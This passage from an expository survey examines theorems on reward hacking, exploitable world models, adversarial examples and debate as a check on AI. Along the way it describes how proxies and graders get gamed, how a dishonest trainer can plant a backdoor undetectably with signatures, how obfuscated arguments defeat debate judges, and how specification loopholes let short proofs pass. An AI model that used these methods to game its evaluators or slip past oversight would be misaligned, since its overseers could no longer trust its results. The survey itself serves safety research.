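For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They prove it by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which would reverse every ranking. When two policies that differed in value first become equal, no ranking has yet reversed, so the reward function at that point is unhackable. It is not equivalent to the true reward, because it no longer ranks one of those two policies above the other. The result covers all policies that never act at random, because a finite environment has finitely many of them.

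*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem, which said that an interesting unhackable proxy exists whenever two policies in the set behave differently. This fails when the set contains only those two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other. A proxy can then only rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way or rank them equally, and none of these makes it an interesting unhackable proxy. The same problem arises for any set of policies whose visit counts lie on a single line, where a visit count records how often a policy takes each action in each situation. In such a set, a reward function that gives the same value to two policies with different visit counts gives the same value to all of them. The corrected theorem excludes these sets, and the paper describes the mistake as minor.

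The positive result gives designers little help in practice. Its construction starts from the true reward, which they don't have, and may produce a proxy that differs from the true reward in only one comparison. An environment with two situations and two actions has four policies that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy that only turns differences into ties could make exactly one pair of these policies tie before it became constant.

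### How much a reversed ranking matters

An unhackable proxy must get every comparison between plans right, but a proxy can identify a good plan without doing so. Suppose three plans are truly worth 10, 5 and 4, and a proxy scores them 9, 3 and 4. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the third plan above the second. But it still gives the best plan the highest score, so an actor that maximises the score will choose that plan.

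An unhackable proxy can even do worse. If it scores the same three plans 1, 1 and 0, it never reverses a ranking, but an actor may choose the plan worth 5 because its score is tied for highest.

So the theorem on hackability does not rule out a robust grader in any of the three senses. A grader that is robust in sense (a) may still rank two plans in the wrong order, which makes it hackable, but the values of those plans differ by at most twice the grader's largest error.

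Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a complex behaviour with a low proxy value and a high true value counts as evidence of hackability, even though an agent maximising the proxy is unlikely to come across it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change along the way. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

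Despite these limits, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. The claim that they are hackable is well supported, but the claim that they cannot be safely optimised does not follow without an account of how large the reversals are and whether optimisation leads to them. The theorem does show that a task's being narrow is not enough to make a proxy for it perfectly safe. Designers who want a guarantee have to restrict the policies, limit the search, or accept small reversals and bound their size.

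### Attributes that the score leaves out

A proxy that ignores something valuable can do much more harm than a small reversal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, considers a world with several valuable attributes and a proxy that depends on only some of them. The proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes. If an agent keeps raising the proxy's value and eventually settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

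The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could raise the proxy by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts. The agent would therefore not have settled there.

For example, suppose an agent divides 100 hours between making diamonds and keeping a mine safe. If it spends *a* hours on diamonds and *b* on safety, the true value is √*a* + √*b*, but the proxy counts only √*a*. An agent that starts with 10 hours on diamonds has a true value of about 12.6. As it moves hours from safety to diamonds, the true value rises to about 14.1 at an even split and then falls to 10 when safety gets none, while the proxy rises throughout. If the true value were log *a* + log *b*, it would fall without limit as *b* approached zero.

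This result gives exact conditions for Russell's observation that unconstrained features tend to go to extremes. The main condition is that the features compete for resources. If the mine produced more diamonds when it was safe, the agent would keep it safe even though the proxy didn't measure safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further assumptions to show that the true value can become arbitrarily low. According to Skalse and colleagues, these are that each further increase in an attribute adds less value and requires giving up more of the others.

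The economists Holmström and Milgrom studied a similar problem in 1991. They proved that workers with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their framework to AI, with the reward model as the incomplete measure of performance. It concludes that reward hacking is "a structural inevitability" whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation, and that its severity grows without bound in agentic systems.

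The word "inevitability" is stronger than the assumption supports. The conclusion holds only if the evaluation misses something that matters and the agent can divert effort from it. A program that checks for checkmate misses nothing about whether a player has won, however many squares and pieces the game has. Distorted effort also does not always ruin the result. A robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom has no reason to clean the kitchen, but it still cleans two rooms. For ambitious real-world plans, though, it is hard to think of an evaluation that leaves nothing out, so the assumption will usually hold.

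*Better Call Reward* (2026), a workshop paper on legal reasoning models, proves a narrower result about proxies that reward surface features of an answer and have no penalty for abstaining. Under such a proxy, the best policy is never to commit to an answer. The paper's experiment agrees with the proof, since training raised the proxy on 84 held-out examples without making the answers more correct. The theorem shows that the missing term is a penalty for abstaining, which the designers could add, although Arbital's warning about patches applies to this one too.

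### Planning with an imperfect world model

One of Turner's diamond graders counts diamonds in a prediction of the future. Even if its definition of a diamond were perfect, its score would be wrong whenever the prediction was wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* isolates this error by assuming that the reward function is right and the model of the world is wrong.

A world model, in this sense, gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state. Write J_T(π) for the value of policy π if T describes the world. The true model T and the agent's model T′ are *exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

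J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

An agent that trusts T′ would then replace a better policy with a worse one. This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, with models of the world in place of reward functions.

The impossibility result is also similar to the one for hackability. On any set of policies that contains an open set, T and T′ are exploitable unless they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not avoid either result.

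The older proof does not apply here, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards but depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way. The new proof uses the fact that the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. This ratio is smooth, so under each model, almost every policy has a direction in which the value rises fastest. If the two models' directions differ somewhere in the open set, a small step can improve the policy according to one model and worsen it according to the other. If they agree throughout the open set, the paper shows that the models must rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem follows as a special case.

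Finite sets of policies have no matching guarantee. The paper describes a task with two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. The agent is equally likely to start in either state. The first policy always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third does so only in the first state. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first policy receives the maximum reward, the second receives none, and the third falls in between. Every world model therefore ranks the three policies correctly, so all the models are equivalent and no interesting unexploitable one exists.

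The example itself is harmless, although the paper presents the result as bad news. It shows that the guarantee for rewards does not extend to world models, but not that a planner choosing from a finite set will exploit its model's errors. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets allow an interesting unexploitable model.

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a tolerant version. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if each prefers its own policy by more than ε. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the models' predictions for any state and action, measured by total variation distance, which is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event at the next step. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is then roughly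 the number of steps ahead that the agent cares about. The models are not ε-exploitable, on any set of policies, if h is at most the *safe horizon*

H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

To derive this, the paper starts from an earlier result that the two models' values for any one policy differ by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If each model scores its own policy more than ε above the other model's policy, the two models' scores for each policy differ by amounts that add up to more than 2ε. Each difference is at most B, so B must exceed ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

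If ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in a single step, and the model's predictions are off by at most 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. At 0.01% it is 101 steps, and at one in a million it is 1,001. Planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. Turner's diamond grader looks a century ahead. With daily steps and an effective horizon that long, about 36,500 steps, the guarantee requires every prediction to be off by less than about one in a billion.

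No formula that uses only ε and δ can guarantee a longer horizon, because the paper constructs a pair of models that becomes exploitable as soon as h exceeds H, though many pairs do better. In an environment with three states and an effective horizon of 10, the paper tests policies that choose between two actions with the same probabilities in every state. One pair of models had δ = 0.64 and could mislead a planner by up to 4.35 on each side, while the formula allowed 8.52. In another pair, a blend of the true probabilities and uniform guessing had δ = 0.14 but ranked all these policies correctly. A planner that looks beyond the safe horizon therefore has no guarantee, but its model may still rank policies well enough.

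The formula requires δ to be small for every state and action. Developers usually measure average error on the data they have, which can be tiny even if the model is badly wrong in states the data rarely cover. Suppose a model is correct everywhere except in one such state, where it wrongly predicts the maximum reward from then on. Its average error is close to zero, but a planner using the model will go to that state if it can. The planner's regret, the gap in true value between the best policy and the one it chose, can then be nearly as large as the task allows.

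## Theorems on whether classifiers must have adversarial inputs

The theorems on proxies assume a score that is already wrong somewhere. Other theorems, about classifiers, concern whether designers could avoid such errors. Most of these assume an attacker who can make only small changes to an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and who is therefore a weaker opponent than a planner.

### An error near almost every input

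*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple task, in which a classifier must say which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mislabelled one is at most about 0.10, wherever the errors are. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

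This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area is close to its equator, no matter which point is the pole. In n dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.045 for n = 500. A cap around the pole that covers 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10, so most points are about that far from it. By an older theorem in geometry, a cap has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere among sets of a given size, so errors arranged in any other way are at least as close on average.

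The bound on the average distance grows only slowly as the error rate falls, and is still only about 0.4 at one error in 10²⁰ points. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million test points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors, but a classifier for this task need not make any. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) point out in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that a rule based on the input's distance from the centre solves the task robustly. A network of a suitable form also learned a perfect solution from 50 million examples. When trained on only a million examples, the same kind of network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and adversarial inputs existed.

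### Inputs made of steps

A space has concentration of measure if every set that fills at least half of it lies close to almost every point. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that in any such space, if a classifier has a constant error rate, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

One of their cases resembles plans. Suppose each input has n steps drawn independently, and the distance between two inputs is the number of steps that differ. If a fraction μ of inputs are errors, the share of inputs within b changed steps of an error is at least

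1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ.

An error can be any bad event, so the result also covers a grader that badly overrates some plans. If it badly overrates 1% of plans with 10,000 steps, then at least 99% of plans are within 304 changed steps of a badly overrated one. If it badly overrates only one plan in 10²⁰, 712 changed steps are enough. Short plans are safer. With 50 steps, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 22 steps, and a rate of one in 10²⁰ gives no guarantee that most plans are near a badly overrated one.

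These are percentages of all plans whose steps are drawn independently, and nearly all such plans are gibberish. The sensible ones are so few that they could all be in the 1% that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Classes that fill little of the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a bound that does not assume any errors. Consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of a sphere of radius 1, and let V be the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. A random member of the class is either mislabelled or within ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

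1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

If the class is spread evenly over half of the sphere, V is 2, and in 500 dimensions more than 99.99% of its members are mislabelled or within 0.2 of a point with another label.

A nearby point with a different label is not always an error, though. If the classes are the northern and southern halves of the sphere, the bound holds even for a perfect classifier, because nearly every northern point is so close to the equator that a small push changes its true class.

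The bound also depends on how spread out the class is. If a class occupies less than 1/35,000 of the sphere, V is above 35,000, and the bound guarantees nothing at a distance of 0.2. Real images fill very little of the space of possible images, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This adds many dimensions, but they prove that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows only in proportion to the images' width. High dimension alone therefore does not make classifiers vulnerable. They call the question of whether adversarial inputs are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

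Gilmer and colleagues also found that the geometry of handwritten digits allows a classifier's errors to be much farther from a random image than an ordinary network's errors are. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the images and is an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. An ordinary network that mislabelled 0.7% of images had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

Recent theory has not revived the general claim that adversarial inputs are inevitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the geometry of spheres alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to image networks with random weights. It also cites proofs that some trained two-layer networks have adversarial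 inputs. These results concern particular kinds of network, so a different classifier might still be robust on the same task.

### When a robust classifier exists

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog by less than r, the changed picture is still less than r from the class of dog pictures and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same.

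They then measured the distances in four standard image sets. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the closest training images from different categories were 0.212 apart, which gives r = 0.106. Experiments on adversarial inputs usually allow changes of about 0.031. The other sets also had enough separation, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

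Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured collections of images, not the distribution the images came from. The classifier in the proof also requires the distance from its input to every possible picture of a dog, including those nobody has taken. So the theorem shows that geometry does not prevent robustness on these tasks, but it does not give designers a way to achieve that robustness.

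*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), by Pal, Sulam and Vidal, explains why the earlier theorems leave this possibility open. It proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that nearly all of its members lie in a tiny part of the input space. If a classifier gives a label to at most half of a high-dimensional space, nearly all of that region is close to its edge, and the class members that are safe from small changes must fit into the rest. Concentration is necessary but not sufficient, because two concentrated classes could still touch, and then no classifier could separate them robustly.

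Good and bad plans are much less clearly separated than dogs and cats. Deleting the step that closes a gas valve can turn a good plan into a fatal one. If distance is the number of changed steps, the two plans are as close as different plans can be, so Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply.

### Robust classifiers that are too hard to learn

Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons known algorithms produce vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They think a robust classifier probably exists for images, because people seem to classify images robustly.

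They also prove that a lack of data need not be the obstacle to robustness. If a robust classifier exists among a finite set of candidates, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one that is nearly as robust. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the data needed.

However, computation can be the obstacle. Bubeck and colleagues hide the robust difference between two classes in a few randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional space. Along those directions, the classes are far apart but have many of the same averages as ordinary random noise. An efficient algorithm can learn a simple linear rule that separates the classes, but the rule is not robust to small changes to the input. An algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs a number of queries that grows exponentially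 with the dimension to find a robust rule. Most standard learning algorithms, including the gradient methods that train neural networks, learn this way.

Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or judging plans is like this constructed task. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning, but emphasises the amount of training data. This is compatible with Bubeck and colleagues' result on data, which allows the learner unlimited computing time, because practical methods may need far more examples.

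### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Designers may also be unable to tell whether a classifier is robust. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor, a secret way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

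One way to build it uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds a routine that reads one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and takes over the decision if the signature is valid. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an application on which the altered classifier and the original differ. This is true even for someone who can read the code, although the code may reveal the signature check.

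For some simple networks, the company can hide the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. These networks have one hidden layer with random weights, and the company tampers only with how it draws those weights. The inspector could not efficiently tell the result from an honestly trained network without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Even if a training algorithm always produced robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier that has an adversarial input near every ordinary input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. For training algorithms in general, this result applies only to tests that query the classifier without reading its weights.

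Designers who control the form of the classifier can do better. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* uses networks whose scores can't change by more than the distance the input moves. If one label's score leads all the others by 0.2, no change to the input smaller than 0.1 can make the classifier choose a different label. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, which works even if the trainer was dishonest. This neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

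These backdoors require a dishonest trainer, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such errors. They would matter for a grader that an untrusted AI helped build.

### Errors that exist but cannot be found

Adding the signature backdoor to a robust classifier creates an adversarial input near every ordinary input, but only someone with the key can find these adversarial inputs. The altered classifier therefore fails sense (b) of robustness, which covers every possible input, but meets sense (c) against any efficient attacker without the key.

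*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, uses a defence in which genuine inputs carry a signature that the classifier can check and an attacker cannot forge. Adversarial inputs still exist, but an attacker with limited computing time is much less likely to find one than an attacker with unlimited time.

This would do little to help a grader of new plans. Someone would have to sign each plan before the grader would accept it, so the grader would only be checking plans against an approved list, and a plan the actor had just invented would have no signature.

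Errors that nobody deliberately hid may be much easier to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that efficiently find the nearby errors implied by the geometry, if the error rate is not negligible. A rate of 1% is high enough for inputs made of independent steps. The result does not apply to valid signatures, which are far too rare.

### A planner that may submit anything

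A grader needs much more than robustness to small changes, because an actor can submit any plan. The nearest-class rule in Yang and colleagues' proof assigns a label even to meaningless patterns, and the theorem does not protect against patterns like those Nguyen and colleagues evolved.

Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier could avoid their bounds if it were allowed to answer "I don't know". An attacker could still alter ordinary images so that the classifier gives that answer. The option protects a grader better than it protects a classifier, because an actor that wants a high grade gains nothing when the grader refuses to grade its plan. However, the grader may also refuse good plans.

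The geometric theorems also do not prove Turner's claim that every useful grader has badly overrated plans. Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues assume a nonzero error rate and work out how close the errors are to typical inputs. If an error means a grade that breaks the guarantee in question, senses (a) and (b) depend on whether any errors exist, while sense (c) depends on whether the actor can find them. All three senses also leave open whether designers can train a suitable grader. Bubeck and colleagues' task shows that they may be unable to do so even when a robust solution exists.

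The geometry matters most to designers who allow an actor only small changes to familiar plans, because that actor is like someone altering a photograph to fool a classifier. Even with a limit on the number of steps it can change, the actor may be able to turn nearly any familiar plan into one the grader misjudges. Whether it can depends on how familiar plans are distributed, which none of these theorems establishes.

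## Theorems on checkers that withstand stronger provers

Some graders withstand any search. A program that checks completed sudoku grids, like the program that tests for checkmate, is robust in sense (a) because it is right about all of the roughly 2 × 10⁷⁷ ways to fill an empty grid. It is also useful, because puzzles on much larger grids can be too hard for every known solving method while checking stays quick.

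A completed grid is its own evidence, but many claims come with nothing to show. If someone says that a huge puzzle has no solution, or exactly 4,096 of them, the obvious check is to try every possible grid. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a better way in 1985, the interactive proof. A prover, which may be dishonest and has unlimited computing power, exchanges messages with a verifier, which has little computing time but can draw random numbers. The protocol must give two guarantees:

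- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a stated small probability, whatever it does.

Soundness protects the verifier from false claims, but the protocol also needs completeness to be useful. A verifier that rejects every claim is perfectly sound but useless, like the grader that gives every plan a zero.

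### A sum checked in three rounds

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, lets a verifier check a sum without adding up all its terms. Take the polynomial g(x, y, z) = x²y + y²z + z²x. A prover claims that the values of g add up to 6 over the eight points where x, y and z are each 0 or 1. Both sides do arithmetic in a field of 101 elements, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

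- Round 1: The prover adds up g over y and z only and sends the result, 2x² + 2x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 5, add up to 6. It then draws a random x, say 10, where the polynomial equals 221, or 19 after division by 101.
- Round 2: The prover now has to show that g(10, y, z) adds up to 19 over y and z. It sends y² + 99y + 10. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 110, which add up to 120, or 19. The verifier draws y = 7, where the polynomial equals 45.
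- Round 3: The prover has to show that g(10, 7, z) adds up to 45 over z. It sends 10z² + 49z + 94, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 247, or 45. The verifier draws z = 3, where the polynomial equals 28.

Finally, the verifier works out g(10, 7, 3) for itself. It gets 937, or 28, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum was 7. Its first polynomial would need values at 0 and 1 that add up to 7, so the prover could not send the true polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the random x is one of those points with probability at most 2/101. Otherwise, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. The same bound applies in rounds 2 and 3, and then the verifier computes the last value itself, which exposes a claim that is still false. The verifier therefore accepts the false sum with probability at most 6/101, or about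 6%. In general, the limit is the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field.

A larger field makes the risk negligible. With 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, the same lie succeeds fewer than three times in 10¹⁸. The verifier's work also grows much more slowly than the number of terms in the sum. A sum over 100 variables has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial.

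The protocol applies to puzzles because a polynomial can express logical rules. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x and "x and y" becomes xy. The rules together become a polynomial that equals 1 at every solution and 0 at every other assignment of 0s and 1s, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. If the field is larger than any possible count, a prover can show that a puzzle has no solution by showing that this sum is 0.

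The verifier can err, since some random numbers would lead it to accept a false claim. The prover can't exploit these errors, even with the verifier's full source code and unlimited time to study it, because it must commit to each polynomial before it sees the next number. A prover that could predict the numbers could easily get a false claim accepted by sending a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at the next point drawn. The protocol is thus robust in sense (c), against an optimiser that has unlimited computing power but doesn't know the draws in advance. If the prover may try again after each rejection, the risk grows with each attempt, but with the larger field it is still less than three in 10¹² after a million attempts.

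### What a weak verifier can check

Adi Shamir used the technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, meaning that the verifier's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, on a board of any size. The theorem means that a weak verifier can get a trustworthy answer to any such question from an untrustworthy prover with unlimited computing power.

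A related result, the PCP theorem, shows that spot checks, which guarantee little for an ordinary grader, can be made reliable for mathematical proofs. Any proof can be rewritten so that a checker who reads a fixed number of randomly chosen letters will judge it with 99% accuracy, because the rewriting spreads any mistake across the whole text.

These theorems have two limitations. An honest prover may need enormous computing power, since in the sum-check protocol it must add up all the terms that the verifier skips. The verifier also needs a complete formal description of the question, because the proof of IP = PSPACE turns every step of a computation into polynomials, and there is no such description for asking a person whether an outcome is acceptable.

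### Debate

A second prover can get around the missing description. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other before a human judge, with a reward for the winner. Asked where to go on vacation, one AI may say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last point in dispute, which is far less work than comparing the two places in every respect.

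The theorem in "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. If the algorithm checks a single answer, such as a completed sudoku grid, it can handle questions in the class NP. Each further turn of debate extends the range of questions, and with polynomially many turns, debate between optimal players can settle every question in PSPACE.

For example, suppose Alice says that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are below 512. If she gives the true figure of 97, she is claiming 76 for the upper half, one too many, and Bob challenges that half. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proved that the number of places a judge must look in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

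The theorem assumes that the judge is right about the last small question and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as only analogies. They treat their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as an empirical question.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can challenge the false half of an argument only if he can tell which half is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people on physics questions, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

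Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime. To deny this, a dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone, since a judge might see that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime.

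The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because honest arguments can also be long chains in which every step has to be correct. In two honest arguments that the researchers partly laid out, the debaters' probabilities for a final step were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they consider unreasonable to ask. Checking steps at random does not help much either, because in an argument with 1,000 steps and one unknown flaw, a random check finds the flaw one time in 1,000.

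This greatly weakens the original theorem. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters have only polynomial computing time, the judge can trust only conclusions that a written proof could also establish. These conclusions form the class MA, whose claims have full proofs that a randomised verifier can check in polynomial time.

### Debates that a limited debater can win

One response is to accept the written proof and reduce how much of it the judge must read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one debater writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge rules on that step. The honest side needs little more computing than the task takes, even against a much stronger opponent, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however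 long the argument is. If those judgements vary at random, the guarantee also requires that small changes in their probabilities have only a limited effect on the conclusion.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge, even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates and changes Bob's role. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward proportional to its size.

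Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor, when one of them contains a factor that neither debater can find. Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. Whichever range Alice picks is probably empty, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she divides that range the same way, he will be off by about 0.01. She gains almost nothing from this, and Bob's estimates taken together still imply that her overall claim is false. Her remaining reward comes at the start and depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's estimate for the original question. She maximises that reward by telling the truth.

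Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob can respond in this way without using much more computing than she does. But the limit on his computing depends on how many subclaims she splits each claim into. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 when q is 2 and about a billion when q is 10.

Completeness also requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, removing that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A single step that needs 100 subclaims to hold has a ρ of 100, since a 1% doubt about each can amount to certainty that one of them is false. Bob can therefore beat a true but unstable argument by expressing small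 doubts about every subclaim. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments.

Even with stable arguments, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice only a small average reward. In a debate d levels deep, the reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five levels. To show from this that Alice answers correctly more than 95% of the time, the proof multiplies Bob's computing budget by a further factor of about 170 billion. This factor is an upper limit, and a better proof might lower it.

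Another weakness matters more for graders of plans. Unlike sum-check, which is sound for every false claim, this protocol is sound only on average over questions from a fixed distribution, and only against an Alice whose strategy is settled before Bob's. An actor that learns to submit new kinds of plan changes the distribution. Bob would need retraining each time, and the guarantee would not cover plans he accepted before retraining. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to remove the need for a second debater by extending efficient single-prover proofs to computations that consult an outside judge.

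All these debate theorems assume that the judge's answers to the smallest questions are true, so they give no guarantee when the judge can be misled about a single step. Experiments with language models have begun to test how debate works without that assumption.

### Machines that check proofs

An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors later found and fixed it. Readers regularly miss such errors in mathematics, and proof assistants exist partly to catch them. One of the main theorems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

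In Lean, a theorem is an expression in a formal language, and a proof is another expression that records which rule justifies each step. People and AIs seldom write out such proofs in full. They use helper programs, which can be large and unreliable, to search for steps and fill in details. The unreliability does no harm, because a proof counts only after the *kernel*, a much smaller program, has checked every step against a fixed set of logical rules. Neither persuasive writing nor a long record of being right has any effect on this check. One small project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, accepts contributions from AI agents on this basis. Its developers claim that even an adversarial agent cannot corrupt their library.

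A careless user can still be fooled by problems outside the kernel. A proof may rest on an added axiom that is false. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which leaves a gap in everything that depends on it. Some commands rely on compiled code that the kernel never checks. An untrusted file can also run programs while Lean is reading it, and could tamper with the reported result. Careful users therefore list the axioms behind a theorem and run a separate checker on the finished proof, which also gives some protection against bugs in the kernel. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) goes through checks of this kind for ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026.

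All of these are faults in the software or in how people use it, and ordinary security work can deal with them, but not with a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone asks for whole numbers with x³ + y³ = z³, which Fermat's last theorem rules out for positive numbers, and forgets to exclude zero. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a correct answer. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 equals 0, so 2 is a correct answer to a request for a number other than 3 that satisfies x − 3 = 0. A theorem about all objects that meet contradictory conditions is also true, but worthless because no such objects exist.

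The kernel is right in each of these cases. A mathematician who found such a loophole would usually report it and correct the statement, but an actor that only wants its proof accepted would use the loophole. Proofs that use loopholes tend to be short, so a search may well find them first.

### 722 manuscripts

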